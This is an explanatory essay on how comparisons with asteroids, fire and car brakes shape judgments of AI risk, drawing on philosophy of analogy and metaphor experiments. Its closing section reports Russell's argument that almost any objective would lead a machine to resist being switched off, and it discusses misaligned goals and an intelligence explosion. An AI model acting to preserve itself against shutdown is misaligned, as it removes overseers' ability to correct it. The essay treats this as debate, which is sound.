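# How comparisons with asteroids, fire departments and car brakes shape judgments of AI risk, and where they mislead

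## What is an argument from analogy, and which ones are made about AI risk?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether future systems could cause a catastrophe for all of humanity. No such catastrophe has happened, so people on all sides explain their views by comparing AI with something familiar: an asteroid on course for Earth, fire and the services that fight it, or a car without brakes. An analogy is a comparison that identifies ways in which two things are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines an argument from analogy as one in which a person cites accepted similarities to support the conclusion that some further similarity exists. Someone can accept the analogy and reject the argument, by agreeing that AI resembles an asteroid in some way but denying that anything follows about what to do.

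*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual tasks that people can do. *Superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people at nearly all of those tasks. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes AGI as its forerunner. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Much of the worry about AI is that alignment will fail. Physics Today's *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review of the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, mentions the danger of an AI whose goals diverge from humanity's.

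An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The word "doom" is looser. Some people use it to mean literal extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two people can therefore give the same odds of "doom" but be worried about different events, and not all of these would be existential catastrophes. A collapse from which people recovered after a century, for example, would not be one.

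The three comparisons differ on how soon to act, how much good acting would do, and who should do it. Comparing advanced AI with an incoming asteroid, as Tegmark (2023) did in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, implies that time is limited and that every year of delay makes the asteroid harder to deflect. Deflection is a technical job that can succeed if it starts early, and governments have to organise it because the asteroid threatens everyone.

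The comparison with fire supports a more patient approach. People made mistakes with fire for a very long time, then invented the extinguisher, the fire exit, the fire alarm and the fire department. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this list from Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, though Tegmark doubts that learning from mistakes will work for AI. If AI is like fire, ordinary institutions can reduce the danger to a tolerable level, and the work falls to inventors, local authorities and a permanent public service.

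In the car comparison, the danger already exists and increases with speed, but engineers know what the remedy is and how to fit it. The manufacturer is responsible first, followed by whoever decides which cars are allowed on the road.

### Source, target and mapping

Philosophers call the familiar case in an analogy the *source*, and the case that the speaker wants to explain the *target*. Here the sources are asteroids, fire and cars, and the target is advanced AI. The *mapping* pairs parts and relations in the source with parts and relations in the target. If somebody says that AI is like fire, fire might stand for AI itself, since both are useful and dangerous, and the lesson would be about living with a powerful tool. Fire might instead stand for the accidents that AI causes. The smoke alarm then corresponds to a test that detects dangerous behaviour in a model, the fire brigade corresponds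 to an agency that can shut the model down, and the lesson is about emergency response. Speakers usually leave most of the mapping unsaid, so a listener can agree with the comparison without knowing which mapping the speaker had in mind.

In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) calls two cases analogous when their parts are related to one another in the same way, even if the parts themselves have little in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the old example of comparing a father's relation to his children with a state's relation to its citizens. It also describes a stricter kind of analogy, in which two systems obey the same equation. A swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit do, so a physicist can apply a result about one to the other. Comparisons about AI risk are of the looser kind, because nobody has an equation that covers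 both superintelligence and asteroids.

A *disanalogy* is a difference between source and target that weakens the conclusion. A difference does this when the conclusion depends on a feature that the target lacks. AI has no wheels, for example, but this doesn't weaken the comparison with a car because the conclusion doesn't depend on wheels.

### What people use analogies for

Sometimes people use a comparison only to explain something unfamiliar. Describing a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) as "autocomplete on steroids" gives a newcomer the rough idea that it works by predicting text. At other times people want to convey how something looks to them. Some call AI a shoggoth, after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, to say that it seems alien underneath even when it appears friendly.

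People also use analogies to support a conclusion by placing AI in a *reference class*, a set of past cases from which they estimate how often something happens. Hanson places AI in the class of past technologies when he observes that it has usually made sense to wait for concrete problems with a technology before working to prevent variations on them.

Anyone who argues from a reference class, such as past technologies, has to collect its members fairly, which isn't necessary when an analogy is only used to explain. A speaker who wants AI to look dangerous can name asbestos and thalidomide, and one who wants it to look safe can name the bicycle and the washing machine. These examples are real, but neither list is a representative sample. To estimate how often past technologies turned out to be dangerous, someone has to choose the list before checking how each one turned out. A speaker who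 offers only one comparison, such as an asteroid or a car, is using a reference class with a single member.

In practice, these uses overlap. A vivid analogy can leave an audience with a detailed belief about how AI will behave, even if the speaker never argued for it. Critics who would drop most analogies from the debate object to this effect in particular.

### The form of the argument

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

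1. The source has feature F and outcome G.
2. The target has feature F.
3. So the target probably has outcome G.

In the car analogy, F might be "moves fast and has no means of stopping" and G might be "crashes". A critic can deny that AI has F, or accept that it does but deny that F leads to G in things other than cars.

Arguments from analogy have a mixed record. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and he was right. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they had inhabitants too. John Norton, a philosopher of science,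 collects further failures in *The Material Theory of Induction*. Lines on the surface of Mars looked like canals, but Mars has none. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves did too, and called this medium the ether. Most physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein introduced relativity theory.

Nobody has found a rule that would accept Franklin's argument and reject Reid's, and there is not even a plausible candidate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The obvious proposal is to count similarities, which would strengthen an argument, and differences, which would weaken it. An example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein shows why counting fails. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Each holds between a thing and itself,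 holds in both directions, and holds between the first and third things if it links the first to the second and the second to the third. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared properties have nothing to do with gathering.

So F has to be relevant to G. Defining relevance as a causal link, though natural, does not separate the good cases from the bad, because, as Norton points out, a wave in water does depend causally on the water. In his view, a fact about the particular case justifies each inference, and people have to discover that fact by investigation. If he is right, someone who argues from asteroids to AI has to support the argument with facts about AI, which the comparison with asteroids cannot provide.

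How much support an analogy needs also depends on how strong a conclusion the speaker draws from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses in which a conclusion may be called plausible: it has some appreciable probability, or it merely deserves investigation. Darwin wrote that his comparison between animal breeding and natural selection made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", and he then asked whether the hypothesis explained the facts. Saying that AI might be like an asteroid, so somebody should check, is a similarly modest claim, and it needs much less support than using the comparison to predict a disaster.

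### Sorting likenesses from differences

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features of source and target into three groups. The *positive analogy* consists of the features that the two are known to share, the *negative analogy* of the known differences, and the *neutral analogy* of the features of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. The terms "positive" and "negative" go back to John Maynard Keynes, who used them in 1921. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) reproduces Hesse's simplest example, a table for considering whether there are humans on the Moon.

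| Earth (source) | Moon (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative |
| humans | ? | neutral |

Counting likenesses and differences doesn't answer the question in the bottom row, whether the Moon has people. Of the two listed, only the difference is relevant, because people need air to breathe and the Moon has no atmosphere. Adding that both bodies are solid, opaque and lit by the sun, as well as round, would not make the Moon any more likely to have people on it.

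Hesse turned this into conditions for an acceptable argument. The features in the source column must be causally connected, and the known differences must not include any essential feature of the source. The inference to people on the Moon fails the second condition. She also required observable similarities between the two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strict, since physicists have drawn important conclusions from shared mathematics alone. Her causal condition may also be too strict, because a strong statistical correlation is sometimes enough.

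With AI the neutral group is large, because nobody has examined a superintelligence and nobody can yet observe many of the features that would decide whether a comparison holds. This ignorance weakens an analogy, though people disagree about how much. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected Reid's argument about the planets because people knew so little about the properties that might matter. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the same argument "suggestive" because Reid claimed so little. Unknown features can also suggest questions to investigate. Physicists who pictured gas molecules as billiard balls knew that both have mass and that only the balls have colour, and the picture led them to ask whether the two also scatter off each other in the same way. An AI analogy can likewise serve as a list of things to find out, as long as nobody assumes that AI matches the source on the features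 still unknown.

### Fifty-five descriptions of AI

Asteroids, fire and brakes are only a few of the many analogies used for AI. *AI is Like…* (Matthijs Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 that experts, policymakers and the public have used, groups them under five themes, and notes what each one brings to a policymaker's attention.

| Theme | One of the analogies | What it emphasises |
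|---|---|---|
| What AI is | a black box | opacity, loss of human understanding, weak accountability |
| How AI works | a "stochastic parrot" | bias, mimicry, fundamental limits |
| How people relate to AI | an animal | legal liability, protection against abusive treatment |
| What people use AI for | the new electricity, or the new fire | use across many industries, effects on inequality |
| Unintended effects of AI | a pollutant of society | the reliability of information online |

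Neither asteroids nor brakes are among the 55 entries in Maas's survey. Fire is listed alongside electricity and the internal combustion engine as a technology that makes others possible, not as a hazard. Some entries, such as "labor substitute" or "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk", are closer to plain descriptions than to comparisons. The survey is good evidence that there are many ways to frame AI, but it does not measure how often people use each one, and Maas does not claim that it is complete.

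Maas's clearest cases of an analogy with practical consequences come from the history of the internet. For more than a decade the US military described the internet and related systems as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. Maas reports that this framing enlarged the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in computer networks. The word can hardly have been the only cause, since attacks on computer networks would have worried the armed forces under any name. But a "space" is something a military can defend and hold, while other descriptions of the internet, such as "information superhighway", suggested commerce and federal regulation of infrastructure.

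His other example is from the mid-2000s, when US judges hearing cases about censorship on search engines tended to compare the engines to older things such as newspaper editorials. The choice of comparison matters because American law gives editors wide freedom to decide what to print. A judge who had started from the telephone company, which has to carry everybody's calls, would have had reason to impose stricter duties on the search engine.

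For AI itself, most of the legal consequences that Maas describes had not yet happened when he wrote. Artists and others had sued the companies behind image generators for copyright infringement, calling the software a sophisticated collage tool that stores compressed copies of the pictures used to train it. Critics objected that the models do not store compressed copies, and some compared the software instead to an art inspector who measures a painting in every possible way but leaves it where it is. The companies are reusing other people's pictures if the collage comparison is right, but if the inspector comparison is more accurate, copyright law may not cover the training at all, or may permit it as fair use.

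## How does a comparison change what people think about a risk?

When someone compares AI with an asteroid, a listener who knows little about AI can fall back on what they know about asteroids. The listener starts with a familiar case, either recalled or supplied by the speaker, and matches its parts to the parts of the new case. Then they fill the gaps in their picture of the new case with what they know about the familiar one. For instance, someone who has never wondered when advanced AI might arrive may assume it has an arrival date, because an asteroid has one.

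### Matching the parts

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that in the matching step, people who hear an analogy discard the attributes of objects, such as the sun's being yellow, and try to keep the relations between objects, such as a planet's revolving around the sun. People told that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow. Physicists gave up the idea of electrons in neat orbits in the 1920s, but the comparison still suggests it.

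People don't keep every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a connected system. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / R²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, R is the distance between them and G is a constant. Each body's acceleration is this force divided by its own mass, so the lighter body accelerates more, which is why the planet goes around the sun and not the other way about. The electrical force in an atom has the same form, with charges in place of masses, and there too the lighter body does the revolving. Temperature appears nowhere in these equations, so nothing else in the comparison depends on it. Gentner called this preference for connected relations over isolated ones the *systematicity principle*. People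 don't need the equations to follow it, because a vague sense that force, mass and motion go together is often enough.

Her evidence at the time included a study in which people wrote down what they took comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean. Judges who didn't know the theory sorted what they wrote into attributes and relations. People wrote more relations than attributes when interpreting the comparisons, but not when describing the objects on their own. They also rated a comparison as more apt when they had found more relations in it.

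Gentner's rules generate candidate inferences based on how closely connected a listener's knowledge is, regardless of whether it is true of the target. The listener still has to decide whether to believe them. People's knowledge about asteroids is very closely connected. An asteroid follows a predictable path, so astronomers can calculate when it will hit, and delay is dangerous because that date is approaching. A speaker may only mean that AI could kill everyone, but a listener who accepts the comparison may still infer the whole chain, including the date, without noticing that the speaker gave no reason to think AI has one.

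### Recalling a case

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, studied whether people can use a story from one field to solve a problem in another. In the problem, a patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions so that they meet there. Before seeing the problem, some participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would explode under a large force but not under small groups, so he divides his army and sends the groups down different roads at the same time.

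In one experiment, the researchers told everyone who had read a story to try to use it. Of the 47 people who had read about the fortress, 76 percent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 percent of the 50 who had read no story. A third group of 45 read about a general who spreads his troops over many roads for a parade, which is the same solution to a different sort of problem. In that group 49 percent proposed converging rays, so a partial match helped, but less than a closer one.

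Fewer people found the solution when the researchers stopped giving the hint. In a later experiment, 27 undergraduates memorised the fortress story and two unrelated ones, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried to solve the tumour problem. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help found the solution, compared with three of the 15 who weren't told, and perhaps only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the second group remembered it but didn't think to use it. These groups were small, but when Gick and Holyoak dropped the unrelated stories and tested another 37 people, 43 percent found the solution before the hint and 76 percent had found it by the end. Pedone et al. (2001) give similar figures in their summary of this research. About 10 percent of people find the solution with no story, about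 30 percent find it with a story, and roughly another 50 percent find it after a hint.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) point out that people connect two cases on their own much less often when the cases come from different fields and look unlike each other. Gentner had suggested that this is because a case that looks like the present one can come to mind through its objects or its relations, while a case that shares only relations can come to mind only through those. The similarities people notice most easily therefore tend to be less useful for working out causes. In her 2025 encyclopedia entry, Gentner lists memory's reliance on surface features among the field's general findings, but adds that researchers later disputed those findings.

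If the finding holds, people think of a case mostly because it looks similar on the surface, but whether they can soundly draw conclusions from it depends on whether the two work in similar ways. Someone who wonders what could go wrong with AI might think of the year 2000 bug because both involve computers. They are less likely to think of an invasive species, which looks nothing like a computer program. But an invasive species would be the better comparison if the main worry is that AI could spread and nobody could get rid of it.

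Irrelevant similarities can also affect advice. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked people to advise on an imaginary foreign crisis. The description included incidental reminders of either Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, or Vietnam. People usually take Munich as a lesson to stand up to aggressors early and Vietnam as a lesson to stay out of foreign conflicts. The reminders shifted the advice, even though they had no bearing on what anyone ought to do.

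In the public debate about AI, the speaker normally supplies the comparison, much as the experimenter gives the hint. The audience doesn't have to search for a case, but it also doesn't see the cases the speaker passed over. Gick and Holyoak's results suggest that being given a comparison narrows what people think of. Participants who had read the fortress story offered an average of 1.17 solutions other than converging rays, compared with 2.12 among those who had read no story. Only 2 percent of those who had read the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28 percent of those who had read no story.

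People also carry bad ideas from one problem to another. In another of the experiments, participants had to work out how to capture the fortress. Twenty-four of them suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, and ten of these later suggested spreading the ray treatment over time. Only three of the other 21 participants suggested this. Spreading the treatment out can't work, because the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The researchers had asked for every idea, even ones that participants would reject, so some of the ten may have seen the flaw.

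### Crime as a beast or a virus

Comparisons may influence people's opinions about policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group and 56 percent of the virus group suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences. The rest mostly suggested reforms, such as better schools or less poverty.

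These answers resemble what people say about real beasts and viruses. In a preliminary survey of 28 people, everyone who imagined a wild animal loose in a city wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, and everyone who imagined an epidemic wanted to find the source and prevent its spread. The students seem to have taken their remedies from the comparison.

Only 3 percent of the students chose the metaphor when the researchers asked which part of the report had most influenced them. Most chose the crime figures. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works without people noticing. That is possible, but some students may have noticed its influence and still cited the figures because a statistic seemed a better justification for their views on policing.

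In follow-up experiments online, a single word, "beast" or "virus", in the opening sentence produced about the same gap as the longer wording. The gap disappeared when participants instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, so merely thinking about beasts or viruses was not enough. In another version, participants chose which aspect of the problem to investigate. The metaphor affected their choice when it came in the first sentence of the report but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what comes after it.

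Some critics believe something similar has happened with AI. In September 2026, Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, quoted Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who complained that too many thinkers fit every event into a story more than a decade old. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, told them that the story predates the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. These comments fit the finding about word order, but they don't show that the story is wrong, because people who had correctly expected a danger before the evidence arrived would also interpret new events in terms of it.

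Thibodeau and Boroditsky later gave people a list of policies to choose from instead of asking for suggestions, since a list might remind them of options the metaphor had made them overlook. They reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the metaphor still affected people's choices.

*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) found no such effect. Steen and colleagues objected that the original paragraph contained other figures of speech, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", that could support either metaphor. They also objected that the original study had no neutral version and didn't measure participants' views beforehand. They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", wrote another set of texts without the supporting figures of speech, and in two of their four experiments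 asked for people's views both before and after reading.

People favored enforcement more after reading about crime, whichever version they read. On a scale from 0 (two reform policies as the top choices) to 2 (two enforcement policies), the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among 253 Dutch participants and from 0.75 to 1.15 among 259 Americans. The metaphor made no detectable difference in either experiment, or in a third with 252 people. But the researchers calculated that experiments of this size had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. They ran a fourth with 1,026 people, and the averages were 1.05 for the beast metaphor, 1.09 for the virus metaphor and 1.10 for the neutral wording.

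Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, traced the disagreement to one item on the list, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and more community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. In Thibodeau and Boroditsky's earlier survey, people had placed it at 59 on a scale where 100 meant pure enforcement, but in 2014 a new sample placed it at 37, on the side of reform. The metaphor also had the most effect on this item. In combined data from Steen's largest experiment and a new one by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 32 percent of the virus group chose neighbourhood watch, compared with 20 percent of the beast group.

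Counting this item as enforcement made the virus group look slightly more punitive than the beast group, the opposite of the original finding. Counting it as reform restored the original direction. The new survey gives researchers a reason to reclassify the item, but a result that reverses when they reclassify one answer isn't strong. So Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran another experiment that left the item out and offered a choice between more police patrols and better education. There, 61.0 percent of the beast group and 53.4 percent of the virus group chose patrols.

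### How large is the effect?

The table shows the share of people in each experiment who favoured enforcement. In two of the experiments people chose what to investigate, and the table shows the share who picked the police or the prisons. The row for Steen and colleagues excludes people who read the neutral wording.

| Experiment | People | Beast | Virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: metaphor in several phrases | 455 | 74% | 56% |
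| Same study: one word | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| Same study: synonym task, no metaphor in the report | 220 | 64% | 65% |
| Same study: what to investigate, metaphor first | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| Same study: what to investigate, metaphor last | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| Steen and colleagues, 2014: largest experiment, first choice of policy | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: combined data, neighbourhood watch as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% |
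| Same study: patrols or education | 521 | 61% | 53% |

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's own analysis puts the gaps at between 4 and 8 percentage points in the later data, down from 17 or 18 in 2011. On Cohen's *w*, a common measure of effect size for such tables, 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. They report values of 0.17 and 0.15 for their 2013 experiments and 0.09 for the choice between patrols and education.

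The later gaps are also less certain than they look. If the metaphor had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as the one between 34 and 30 percent about 16 times in 100 with samples of this size, and a gap as large as the one between 61 and 53 percent about 8 times in 100. Researchers usually want this figure to be below 5. Thibodeau and Boroditsky got figures below 5 with other analyses. For the combined data, they used a statistical model that accounted for factors such as age, sex and politics. For the last experiment, they tested whether more than half of all the answers fitted the metaphor.

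A reasonable guess is that one metaphor in a short text changes the preferences of around 5 people in 100, though the data are also compatible with no effect. The 2011 paper claimed that the metaphor mattered more than whether people were Democrats or Republicans. But in the 2015 experiment, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between readers of the beast and virus versions.

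The fortress story may have had such a large effect because it gave people an idea that hardly any of them would have had otherwise, whereas everybody who reads about crime already knows about police and schools. If so, comparisons should have the most effect on people who haven't thought much about a subject, and many people haven't thought much about how to control a superintelligence. Comparisons about AI are also often more like the fortress story than like a single word, because the speaker explains what the asteroid or the brakes are meant to represent.

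The crime experiments lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show whether the effect fades or builds up over time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that it could build up, because the metaphor affected which information people wanted to see next. Someone who sees crime described as a beast and then reads about prisons may find more reasons to favour enforcement.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

A comparison may also transfer people's feelings about one risk to another. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. One was dread, which is high for hazards that people feel unable to control, that could kill many at once, or that threaten people who never agreed to the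 risk. The other was unfamiliarity, which is high for hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Dread had more influence on people's judgments of risk. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, made a similar point when he told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. As a result, he said, they think of planes as dangerous compared with cars, "when they're really not". He described AI as "obviously not understood and not under our perceived control", which would put it high on both of Slovic's dimensions.

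Asteroids, house fires and cars differ on these dimensions. A large asteroid could kill everyone at once, and no individual could avoid it, so it should arouse great dread. It is unfamiliar in the sense that nobody alive has been through such an impact, although astronomers understand the physics well. A house fire kills a few people at a time, and most households know roughly what to do about one. Cars are more familiar still, and drivers feel in control of them. Without brakes, drivers lose that control, but the danger is still familiar because any driver can imagine pressing the pedal and nothing happening. That is frightening, but the driver imagines one crash, not the end of the world. These placements are based on Slovic's descriptions of the two dimensions, not on people's ratings.

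If the feeling a comparison evokes carries over to AI, the choice of comparison affects how alarmed people are before they hear any argument. Comparing AI to an asteroid would leave it seeming as uncontrollable as it already does, while comparing it to a house fire would make it seem more ordinary. The evidence for this is indirect. In the crime experiments, thinking of a synonym for "beast" didn't make people more punitive, which suggests that a frightening association alone has little effect on policy preferences, but that experiment didn't measure fear. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also objected to Steen and colleagues' neutral wording, because "problem" is less vivid and emotional than "beast" as well as more literal. An experiment comparing the effects of an asteroid and a car would have the same difficulty. If the asteroid made people more worried about AI, they might have inferred that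 the risk was urgent, or they might simply have found asteroids more frightening.

### Experiments on AI

*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that the public uses for AI, because people often struggle to put their attitudes to a new technology into words. These metaphors help show what people think, but they can't show that a metaphor changed anyone's mind, since a person who calls AI a thief may have distrusted it already.

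*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) has a design better suited to that question. Its participants answered questions about AI, read a randomly assigned packet of material that a layperson might find online, and then answered again. The experiment tests language that makes AI sound human, which, unlike a comparison with a hazard, doesn't imply a deadline or a remedy. But the design would also work for comparisons with asteroids, fires and cars. The packets would contain the same facts about AI and differ only in the comparison, and one packet would have no comparison.

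Such an experiment would need around 1,600 people per packet, or about 6,400 for the four packets, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points when about half the participants support a policy. Detecting a difference of 8 points would require about 600 per packet.

Plain information about an AI project can have a much larger effect than the metaphors had in the crime experiments. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public whether they would support a hypothetical project to build an AI that they believed had subjective experience, meaning there would be something it was like to be that AI. Some read that the project had safeguards, some that it had none, and a control group read neither. Each group had 250 to 260 people.

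| What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 34% |
| No safeguards | 21% | 60% |
| Safeguards | 48% | 30% |

Learning that there were no safeguards halved support, while learning that there were some raised it by only 7 points, which could be chance. Someone who compares AI to a car without brakes is mostly saying that it lacks safeguards, and might alarm an audience just as much by saying so directly. However, these figures are for an AI that may have feelings, which raises worries of its own, so they could be quite different for an ordinary AI system.

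## Is advanced AI like an asteroid on its way to Earth?

Tegmark asks readers to suppose that astronomers have found a large asteroid heading for Earth, and that half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He expects people would quickly organise a mission to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI the same odds, and complains that the response so far has mostly been denial, mockery and resignation.

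This reminds Tegmark of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which scientists discover a comet heading for Earth (he calls it an asteroid). They have a workable plan to deflect it, but the plan gets less attention than celebrity gossip, and lobbyists and politicians defeat it while some of the public denies that the comet exists. The film was a satire on climate change, but Tegmark thinks it fits AI even better.

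Most of his article is a list of thirteen things people say about AI, each rewritten as a remark about the asteroid. The table gives six of them.

| The remark | What people say about AI | Tegmark's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | Only brains can be truly intelligent | Intelligence is information processing, and silicon can do that as well as carbon |
| "It won't hit us for a long time" | AGI is many decades away | Experts' estimates have shrunk, and superintelligence may come before most people retire |
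| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Bias, surveillance and job losses matter more | They deserve more attention too, but none of them will matter if everyone is dead |
| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | AI will level off at about human ability | An AI that capable could design a better one |
| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | A smarter AI would be kind, or would only be a tool | People wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it |
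| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can stop progress | Not trying guarantees failure |

The answer in the fourth row comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Tegmark adds that each round of improvement takes years while humans do the research, but might take weeks or hours once people are no longer needed.

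The remarks in the left-hand column sound absurd because anyone with a good telescope could check that the asteroid is there. Nobody can check in the same way that a superintelligence would kill everyone, so a person who doubts it is disputing Tegmark's premise rather than refusing to look at the evidence. The list makes the two hard to tell apart. But the answers in the right-hand column are about AI, and how good they are doesn't depend on the asteroid comparison.

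### A message from the aliens

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, tells a similar story about aliens. He told it in 2014 with Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. In that version, a superior alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity answers, "OK, call us when you get here". In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which TIME quotes, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

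The same year, Russell used an asteroid in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* to answer Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, Russell wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on it. When to start depends on when the problem will arrive and on how long a solution will take, which people can't know in advance. He also argued that, because people are already putting enormous resources into AI, a closer comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

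Russell's point implies that if the danger is T years away and a solution takes L years to develop, work has to start within T − L years. If T is 50 and L could be anything from 10 to 60, someone who waits 40 years will succeed only if L turns out to be 10. If L is 60, it is already too late.

A distant or uncertain date is a poor excuse for doing nothing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had surveyed AI experts, and many of them put superintelligence more than 25 years away. He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that superintelligence was no threat. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* asked in reply whether people should ignore any catastrophe that most experts place more than 25 years ahead. Russell was not predicting an early arrival either. *Russell's Human Compatible*, Hanson's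 review of his book, quotes him as giving a timeline of about eighty years and calling the arrival "inherently unpredictable".

Neither story shows how much work people should do or what kind, and both start from the premise that something dangerous is on its way. The alien story fits AI better in one respect, because aliens and a superintelligence might both react to people's efforts to stop them, while an asteroid doesn't react when people try to deflect it.

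### People are building AI

TIME's profile of Russell says he spent the first half of his career "hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens". Nobody can hasten the arrival of real aliens or an asteroid, because they come whatever people do, whereas AI will arrive only if people build it.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made this objection in autumn 2023, when he worked for Meta. According to DailyAI, Tegmark had posted that the arguments for existential risk could not be refuted "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied in a long post, quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control". It advances because of particular people, he wrote, and those people "have agency in building the Right Things". He was more worried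 that a few companies would use fear of AI to obtain regulations that kept everyone else out.

LeCun is right that AI is not a natural event, but Tegmark never said it was. Tegmark called for a pause, which only makes sense if people can stop, and he lists "It's inevitable" among the excuses. They disagree about whether the people who have this ability will use it well.

One way designers could fail is by building something that does not do what they intended. LeCun argued in 2016 that a catastrophe would take "ridiculously bad design" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*). Russell thinks AI researchers already use a bad design. They give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it, but nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out. LeCun has also said that AIs will have no instinct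 for self-preservation unless people build it in. Russell replies that almost any objective would lead a machine to protect itself, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off. If Russell is right, a designer could produce this behaviour without intending to.

The second is that the builders might see the danger and carry on anyway. People also cause climate change and could in principle stop, but knowing this has not made stopping easy. Each AI developer has rivals, and Tegmark writes that none can pause alone.

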